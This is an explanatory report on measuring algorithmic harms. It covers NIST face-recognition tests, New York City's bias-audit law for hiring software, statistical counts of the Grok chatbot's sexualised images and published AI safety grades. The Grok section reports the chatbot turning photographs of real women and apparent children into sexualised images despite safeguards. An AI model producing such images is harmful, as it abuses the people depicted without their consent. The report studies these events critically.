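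NIST also says that some developers have fixed the differences since 2019. At least one developer has advertised its results. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports that Idemia, a French company, said its algorithm was more than twice as fair as its 20 most accurate competitors. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) was still publicising its place in NIST's rankings, this time for accuracy in searches. So the tests give developers something to compete over. Researchers have a harder time saying how much fairer the tests have made the software, because they have no similar group of untested developers to compare with the tested ones.

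NIST keeps its test photographs secret, so developers can't train on them, as they could have with the parliamentary portraits. But developers choose what to submit, and NIST doesn't test the finished products that customers buy. In 2019 Amazon said it couldn't send Rekognition to NIST because the software ran only on Amazon's own computers.

### The withdrawals of 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM told Congress it was leaving the face-recognition business. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its face-recognition software on 10 June, and Microsoft said it would not sell such software to the police until a federal law regulated the technology. The American Civil Liberties Union, which had campaigned against the sales since 2018, reported that Amazon later extended its pause (ACLU, 2021).

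The timing suggests that the protests prompted this step. The audits had been public for more than a year, and NIST's study for six months, before any of the three companies took it. Kade Crockford, of the ACLU's Massachusetts branch, wrote that Amazon and Microsoft had rebuffed the campaigners and carried on as usual until the protests. This account is fairly persuasive because an ACLU official had reason to credit the years of campaigning instead.

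Competition and the prospect of a law probably mattered too. The Berkman Klein Center's *The two-year fight to stop Amazon from selling face recognition* (2020) quotes Mutale Nkonde, a policy adviser, on IBM's letter to members of Congress, who were then considering a police reform bill. She said IBM was not a big player in face recognition, but its letter had put Amazon in "political danger".

The measured error rates don't explain which companies withdrew. In the last published audit, Microsoft's software mislabelled 1.5% of darker-skinned women and Amazon's mislabelled 31.4%, yet both companies withdrew within days of each other. If accuracy had been the reason, Microsoft could have cited its low error rate and kept selling.

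The audits gave campaigners and politicians something to cite. Shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter to Amazon, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, restricted or banned the technology, and members of Congress proposed several bills. Without the audits, the protests might have had less effect on these products. Nicole Ozer of the ACLU told Fortune (2020) that it had taken Amazon two years to get to this point, which is consistent with the evidence building up and the protests then forcing a decision. Nobody can test that explanation, because all three companies went through the same events at the same time.

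Some critics had argued all along that accuracy was the wrong thing to negotiate over. An accurate system would still let a government track people at a protest, and might track them more effectively than an inaccurate one. Written testimony published by the House Oversight Committee Democrats called for a halt to face recognition in sensitive settings. It also warned that weak standards could become "checkbox certification", which would let companies call a product safe without considering how customers would use it.

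In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire its tools for guessing people's gender, age and emotional state from their faces, partly because customers could use them to stereotype people or deny them services. The Gender Shades audit of the gender tool had already led Microsoft to fix most of the errors found, but not to consider whether it should sell the tool at all.

### Police searches since the withdrawals

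The police could still buy face recognition from other companies, so the withdrawals moved some business to those companies but may not have reduced the number of searches. In a June 2026 talk, Grother used the system of one such company, Clearview AI, to illustrate how an investigation works. If a search returns nothing at a strict threshold, the investigator can lower the threshold and get weaker matches as leads. Error rates NIST measured at the strict threshold then no longer apply.

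Many police systems have had no threshold. They return a fixed number of the most similar faces, say eight, for an officer to review. If the person in the photograph isn't in the database, all eight are wrong, however accurate the algorithm is. The officer has to reject every one of them, and people are bad at comparing photographs of strangers. A better algorithm may make this harder, because the eight wrong faces will look more like the suspect.

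Grother cites two men whom the police arrested by mistake after face-recognition searches, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey. Neither arrest would appear in a measurement of the algorithm alone. Measuring that harm would require counting how often searches lead the police to the wrong person, which depends on the database, the officer and the other evidence as well as the software.

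In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after finding that the system it used to watch customers had produced thousands of false matches.

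## New York City's law on bias audits for hiring software

Buolamwini and Gebru could test face-analysis software because anyone could buy access to it. Outsiders can seldom test software that ranks job applicants, because the employer holds the applications and the scores. New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers pay for such tests and publish the results. The city enacted it in late 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

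Few employers have published an audit. Many that have not may be complying, because the law largely lets employers decide whether it covers their software.

### Which tools count

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or artificial intelligence to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

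Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives its score 40% of the weight in hiring decisions, and the CV and a written test 30% each. The other gives the score 30%, and the CV and the test 35% each. Only the first needs an audit, and an applicant has no way to tell the two apart. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that several of one lawyer's clients set their audits aside after the city published this definition in April 2023. The clients said their staff were involved enough in the decisions that the law did not cover the software.

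An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for another kind of assessment, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it to agree. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

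### What the auditor calculates

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose the software passes 60 of 200 men, or 30%, and 20 of 100 women, or 20%. The men's ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

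A ratio of 0.67 fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law under which a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. The rule comes from federal guidelines on selecting employees, which Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* dates to 1978. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the rule or require any particular ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking the city's law, though the employer may be breaking federal law.

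Many tools give applicants a score instead of passing or failing them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this can miss bias elsewhere in the scores. For example, suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 come from one group and four from the other, the interview rates are 16% and 4%, which gives a ratio of 0.25.

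Combining results for different jobs can also hide bias. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. This could happen if a tool favoured one group for engineering jobs and the other for sales jobs by the same amount, so that the biases cancelled out in the total.

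The city left much of the method to the auditors. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules don't specify what evidence an auditor should collect, or whether to test the software alone or the whole hiring decision. If an auditor tests only the software, the result can't show what recruiters do with the scores.

### What 155 students found

In autumn 2023, four months after enforcement began, researchers sent 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits and notices on employers' websites. The students searched as job applicants might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers published the results in *Null Compliance* (2024):

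| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it shows little about other employers, such as those that hire warehouse staff.

A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such software, may have decided that its use isn't covered, may be waiting for an auditor, or may never have heard of the law. A missing notice proves even less, because an employer can send notices to applicants privately. Some of these situations would break the law and others wouldn't, but an outsider can't tell which applies, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

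It also means that nobody can calculate a compliance rate. 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 9% if 200 did. When Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

The audits that existed were little use to applicants. Students looking for them clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, and most of what they took for audits were other documents, such as diversity reports. None of the audits explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even a clear audit would lack the most useful comparison, which is with human recruiters, because no law requires employers to publish their recruiters' impact ratios. An applicant who avoided a tool with a ratio of 0.75 might instead be screened by a recruiter whose ratio was 0.6.

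### Good results and missing ones

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But for a companion study, Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors, who said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, failed that rule. Several auditors had clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Another employer posted an audit with two ratios below 0.8 and took it down before the students began looking. It may have stopped using the tool, but it didn't reply when the researchers asked.

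The most likely explanation is that employers mainly publish good results. Posting a low ratio gives evidence to federal investigators and to applicants who want to sue. *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may be telling clients it is safer to break the city's law than to publish a low ratio. The interviews fit this explanation but don't prove it, because auditors see only their own clients and none of the employers has publicly explained its decision.

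Comparing the sums involved makes the choice look closer. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year for one violation, more than the $365,000 that the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid in 2023 in the first federal settlement over biased hiring software. But an employer pays the fine only if the city catches it, and a private lawsuit could cost far more than iTutorGroup paid. iTutorGroup's software had automatically rejected older applicants, and the city's law doesn't require auditors to test for age bias.

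A good published ratio may reveal little about the employer that posted it. An employer can use data pooled from other customers of the same software vendor if it contributes its own. Some employers just posted the vendor's report, so there were only 13 different audits among the 18. Auditors also often can't examine the vendor's training data or how the software works. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also found problems with the data's reliability and with how well it represented different groups, though their firm sells software for complying with the law.

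Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they omitted about 20% of the ratios for this reason. The exemption has a good statistical basis, because a single result can noticeably change a small group's selection rate. If three of 15 applicants pass, the rate is 20%, and one more pass would raise it to 27%. But most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups, so the audits provide the least information about some of the people most likely to face discrimination.

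### Two years of enforcement

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gave to software, so they seldom know whether they have grounds for a complaint. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined those two years and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

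The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department did not use its own enforcement workbook or the help available from the city's technology office when it assessed these companies.

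These were potential violations, and one company could account for several, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The choice of companies matters more, because all 32 were on lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled from published audits. The department therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply, and none that had posted nothing.

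Six months earlier, the department's commissioner at the time had told the city council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the previous mayor had given it no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She added that it had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it had barely looked for them. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and closer reviews of audits. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 violations that the Comptroller's staff had identified. *Null Compliance*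 had described the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the law does allow such investigations but the department rarely carried them out, so its weak enforcement was at least partly a choice.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the new mayor has given him more money and staff. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described his AI strategy as emphasising enforcing existing laws. A month later, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

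This had not yet made much visible difference to Local Law 144 by the summer of 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (August 2026) still warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk, and its account of the law gave no example of a fine.

### Whether employers changed their software

The best evidence of changed conduct is that some employers stopped using the software. *Null Compliance* cites one company that said it had stopped using covered tools for jobs in New York City but used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that other employers were avoiding the tools, even though the city had not yet taken any enforcement action. About 25 companies had published audits by then.

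When an employer stops using a hiring tool, applicants no longer face the tool's bias, but the recruiters who replace it may be fairer or more prejudiced, and nobody publishes the figures needed to compare them. Other employers may have kept the software and given its score slightly less weight, which would mean the law no longer covered them even though the tool hadn't changed.

There is much less evidence that anyone made a tool fairer. Vendors build most of these tools, but the law puts its duties on their customers. A vendor might fix a biased tool to keep those customers, as IBM and Microsoft fixed their face-analysis software after Gender Shades. To show that a vendor had done this, researchers would need audits of the same tool before and after the change. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and employers can take old ones down. Even if the ratio rose between audits, the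 reason might only be that different people had applied.

Federal law was supposed to supply the pressure that the city's law lacks, since a low ratio could lead to a discrimination case, but that threat has weakened. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't have the force of law, so applicants can still sue. But the federal employment regulator has since sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Employers may now feel safer publishing a low ratio, but they also have less reason to raise it.

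The same regulator voted in July 2026 to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workers (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). *Local Law 144 of 2021* (New York City Council, 2021) uses the federal reports that collect this data to define the groups auditors must compare. If the proposal becomes final, the city may have to write its own list of groups.

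### The case for the law as a first step

*Null Compliance* argues that the law still has some value and is most likely to work inside companies, by making employers measure what their software does, discuss the results, and ask whether they need the software. The law has also created a market for auditors and a place to try out methods. An employer that paid for an audit and hid the result still learned the result, and may have acted on it. There is some evidence for this idea from Wisconsin, where hospitals that received private reports on their performance improved more than those that received none.

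This is a reasonable defence of a new law, but it is hard to test because any benefits would be invisible to outsiders. It is also weakest for the employers that matter most, those that suspect their tools are biased, because they can avoid finding out by deciding that the law doesn't apply.

The researchers propose closing that loophole by covering any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives the result. They also want employers to send audits in a standard format to a single public collection. They suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they accept that any cut-off would be arbitrary and blunt. Giving employers that publish honestly some protection from lawsuits might also help, though it could reduce applicants' chance of compensation.

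Some states have designed their laws differently. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone measures it. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York City's but requires notices rather than audits. Courts there may consider an employer's bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, so employers have some reason to test their software and show the results, at least once someone has sued.

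## Counts of sexualised images made by the Grok chatbot

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X that posts its images publicly. Outsiders could therefore count the images without the company's help, much as engineers had measured diesel exhaust on the road. An employer, by contrast, can keep its hiring software's scores private.

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users used Grok to turn photographs of real people, mostly women but also some children, into sexualised images. X restricted the feature within days of the first published counts. The most widely quoted totals came out after X had imposed both of its main restrictions.

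### The order of events

Requests for such images grew during December. On 28 December Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit. On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before that date and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on it.

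Working for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) published the first count in *Grok Unleashed*. The next count, by the independent researcher Genevieve Oh, appeared in Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, released their totals on the same day. The table lists these counts alongside actions by X and by governments. The dates of the British regulator's actions come from Ofcom (2026).

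| January 2026 | Published count | Governments and regulators | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | France opens an investigation | |
| 5 | Bouchaud: 53% of 20,000 images show people in minimal clothing | Ofcom contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January | |
| 7 | Oh: about 6,700 sexualised images an hour | | |
| 8–9 | | The European Commission tells X to keep its Grok records until the end of 2026 | Limits the feature to paying users |
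| 12 | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation. Malaysia and Indonesia have blocked Grok by this date | |
| 14–15 | | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Says Grok's account will no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing |
| 20 | AI Forensics: under 10% in minimal clothing on 13–14 January | | |
| 22 | New York Times: at least 1.8 million. CCDH: about 3 million | | |

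Sources differ by a day on when X imposed each restriction, perhaps because of time zones.

### The first counts

Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting them by content. A Google AI model classified each image, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. Bouchaud also examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Almost all were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. This suggests that few people were altering pictures of themselves, although the figure covers all requests, not only those for images.

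Oh's count covered 24 hours. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports her figure of 6,700 as the total for that period, while Bloomberg reports it as an hourly rate. The hourly rate fits the later estimates much better, since 1.8 million images in nine days is about 8,300 an hour.

*Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, analysed 1,625 requests collected on 7 January. Women were the subject of 72% of them, and 98% of those were sexualised. All the requests were for abusive images, so the figures describe the abuse but can't be used to estimate how much of Grok's output was abusive.

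### Estimating a total from a sample

CCDH's estimate is the easiest to reconstruct. The group drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the about 4.6 million that Grok had posted over 11 days. It then used an OpenAI model to identify sexualised images, which it defined as those showing a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

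The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports CCDH's results. Of the images in the sample, 12,995 (64.975%) were sexualised. CCDH multiplied that share by the number of images Grok had posted to estimate that 3,002,712 were sexualised, which implies a total of about 4,621,000 images.

A different random sample would have given a slightly different share. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found and n is the sample size. Here it is 0.66 percentage points, or about 31,000 images, which puts the total between 2.97 and 3.03 million. The margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on how many images Grok posted, so a sample of 20,000 images was easily large enough.

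That margin assumes the model sorted every image correctly. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that the model had an F1 score of 95%. This score combines the share of flagged images that were actually sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the model caught. If 9% of the flagged images were mistakes and the model missed almost nothing, the true total would be about 2.75 million. If the model wrongly flagged almost no images but missed 9% of the sexualised ones, it would be about 3.28 million. Both cases are compatible with a score of 95%, so sorting errors could shift the estimate several times more than sampling error.

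The definition of a sexualised image matters even more. Conger and colleagues used one model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They analysed 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January and conservatively estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women, which gives 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images. With a sample this large, the sampling error would be little more than a tenth of a percentage point. The gap of 1.2 million between this estimate and CCDH's must therefore come mainly from what each group counted. CCDH included men and children, and its period was two days longer.

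Neither group could measure consent, so both totals could include an adult who asked Grok for a picture of herself in swimwear. Euronews (2026) wrote of millions of "non-consensual sexually explicit images", which claims more than either count supports. The safest summary is that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, many of them photographs altered without the subject's consent.

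### Images of apparent children

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children, about 0.5% of its sample, and scaled this up to an estimated 23,338 on X. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, so finding ten more or ten fewer would have changed the estimate by about 2,300. The 95% range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000, a margin of 19% either way, compared with 1% for the overall total.

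People at CCDH checked all the images of children by hand to confirm that the subjects were clearly minors. This removed false alarms but didn't recover images the model had missed. The group counted cartoon-style images of children separately and estimated that there were 9,900.

Bouchaud's figures suggest a lower number. In that sample, 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of those people were not in minimal clothing. A manual check found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample. The same share of all the images CCDH studied would be about 6,900. The two samples differ in dates and definitions, so this doesn't refute CCDH's estimate, but it does show how much an estimate can vary when the sample contains so few cases.

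Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That number is CCDH's central estimate, not a minimum, and it includes images of children in swimwear, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition. Nobody has published an estimate of how many were illegal, but regulators didn't need one to act because a single illegal image breaks the law.

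### What made X restrict the feature

The totals of 1.8 million and 3 million can't have caused either restriction, since they came out a week after the second one. The counts by Bouchaud and Oh came out before the first restriction and could have contributed. But after two members of parliament intervened, France opened its investigation before anyone had published a count. Ofcom contacted X on the day Bouchaud's count came out. When it announced its investigation a week later, Ofcom cited "deeply concerning reports" and gave no figures.

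Publicly visible examples of Grok's sexualised images were enough to start the official response. Some of the women in the images protested on X. Exposing Volkswagen, by contrast, required an instrument because nobody can see nitrogen oxides.

X had a commercial reason to leave the feature alone. On 6 January its head of product said that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. But X also faced legal pressure. Sharing intimate images without consent was already a crime in Britain, and Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or ask a court to have a site blocked. X put the feature behind a paywall just as Ofcom's deadline was running out. The second restriction followed the blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia and the start of formal investigations by Ofcom and India.

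*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that several countries had threatened to suspend X and Grok. It also reports that X blocked alterations worldwide that put real people in revealing clothing, but blocked newly generated images of that kind only where they were illegal. Because X varied its rules by jurisdiction, it was probably responding to the law.

Fines and blocking are therefore the best explanation for the restrictions, and the early counts were at most a secondary cause. The counts did show how common the images were. Bouchaud found that about half of the sampled images showed people in minimal clothing, which would have made it hard for X to blame a few unusual users. It is unknown whether that finding influenced anyone at X.

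### Measurements after the restrictions

The paywall mainly changed who could make the images. Verified users accounted for 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. Grok also posted far fewer images.

AI Forensics then repeated its measurement and found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The number of such images must have fallen by a larger proportion, because Grok was making fewer images altogether. X announced its second restriction only at the end of that period or just after it, so it had probably tightened its filters before the announcement.

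The restrictions brought a real but limited improvement. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account on X now ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions also didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could make more explicit images in private. Some users may have moved there, which would be leakage, but outsiders can't check because they can't draw a random sample of private images.

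Later checks looked for examples instead of estimating a share, so they show that Grok's safeguards could fail but not how often they did. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes reports by NBC in April and WIRED in June. Sexualised images and videos of well-known women were still on Grok's website in June and disappeared shortly afterwards. Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

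### Legal consequences by December 2026

Ofcom's investigation is still open. In an update of 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and made no finding (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because British law doesn't cover that form of image generation (Digital Watch, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*).

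The European Commission hasn't decided its case against X either. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own services. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual reports without assessing Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". X in effect chose what to measure, much as New York's employers can decide that the hiring law doesn't apply to them.

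In the United States, xAI faces lawsuits as well as California's investigation. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock-market listing, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Investors now have the company's own estimate of what it might have to pay.

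The clearest change is in EU law. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The ban's wording, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), also covers child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to general-purpose products such as Grok if they lack adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and that national market regulators are the main enforcers.

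The January totals came well before this law, and press coverage of the ban cited them. But Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, told Euronews that lawmakers had seen a gap in existing law and used a bill already in progress to fill it. The examples might have persuaded them even without the totals.

The ban also covers a different set of images from the one the researchers counted. A picture of an adult in a bikini could be among CCDH's 3 million images and still be legal under the new rule. Grok's account usually refused to make nude images, so many of the images that caused the outcry may fall outside the ban.

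Small offshore websites may be harder to reach than X. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, linked to deepfake pornography. Eight had manipulated images of themselves online at the time, while 22 appeared on pages that linked their names or portraits to tools for making such images. The search took place before the ban applied, so repeating it in a year would be a fair test of whether those tools have become harder to find.

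## Published grades for AI companies

Many AI safety researchers worry most about harms that haven't happened, such as a system escaping its developer's control, so nobody can yet count those harms the way researchers counted Grok's images. Two groups instead publish grades for what AI companies do about such risks, or for how much they disclose about their work.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index about once a year. A foundation model is a large AI model, like the one behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks.

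Both indexes grade practices and disclosure, not harm done, so readers can't tell from a company's grades, good or failing, whether its products have hurt people.

### How seven reviewers arrive at a grade

The latest safety grades, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), cover nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether outsiders test a model before its release and whether the company protects whistleblowers. Seven academics and campaigners then read the evidence for the domains they knew about and gave each company a letter grade in each one.

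The institute converted each letter grade to a number: 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on down to 0 for an F. A plus added about 0.3 and a minus subtracted about 0.3. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
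| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
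| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The overall grade is a composite score, and small differences in it mean very little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026 because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. If five reviewers grade each of the six domains, one reviewer changing one domain from B to C lowers the overall score by about 0.03, as much as OpenAI's score fell. The institute still calls the grade a C+ in one place in its text.

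Averaging also lets a company make up for a serious weakness with good marks elsewhere. The existential safety domain covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A company with an A in the other five domains and an F in this one would average 20/6, or 3.33, and get a B+. Euro NCAP had the same problem when the MG3 kept its four stars after the driver's seat came loose.

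The current harms domain comes closest to measuring harm. Four of its nine indicators are results from standard safety tests of the companies' models. Two indicators added in 2026 cover publicly reported incidents and military use. The institute says the domain probably understates real harm, because deaths and self-harm linked to chatbots are hard to count or attribute. The reviewers criticised xAI for Grok's sexualised images and gave it an F in this domain, but F is the lowest grade and xAI already had one in December 2025, before the scandal.

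### What companies changed between editions

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) was the first edition, and its stated aim was to encourage responsible development. It covered six companies, and the institute still grades all of them. The table compares their scores in that edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the latest edition.

| | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
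|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 42 | 35 | 37 |
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.32 |

All six scores rose in the first year, but the institute also changed the indicators and some of the reviewers, which may explain part of the rise. Since December 2025 only Meta's score has risen.

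Companies do seem to have become more willing to talk to the institute. When it sent them an 85-question survey in 2024, only xAI and Zhipu AI answered in substance. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to documents they had already published, and OpenAI refused to take part. By July 2025 OpenAI was answering too (Future of Life Institute, 2025). *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part in December 2025. Five also took part in July 2026, the first time xAI did not respond.

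The index probably caused some of this, because nobody would answer the survey without it. In 2024 the institute also lowered a company's information-sharing grade by one step for refusing to answer. But that penalty was worth only about 0.05 of an overall score, and the survey had shrunk to 35 questions by 2026. A company that answers the survey also hasn't necessarily made anything safer.

Safety frameworks are more substantial. Each one describes which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks by the first edition, and Meta and xAI have done so since. However, all five had promised frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul, before anyone had graded the companies, and new American state laws and European rules were approaching. Z.ai made the same promise and has received poor grades in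 every edition, but it still has not published a framework.

The index deserves even less credit for the changes in whistleblower policies. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, two months before the first grades. It did so only after public pressure over agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign statement. In July 2025, OpenAI's was still the only full policy that was public, according to a Future of Life Institute indicator sheet (2025).

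That campaign cited the index when it asked other companies to publish theirs. In a later survey, Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that one company, apparently Anthropic, expected to share more soon. Anthropic then released a policy on breaches of its safety framework. The index may have prompted this release, but Anthropic was also facing the campaign and a new Californian law.

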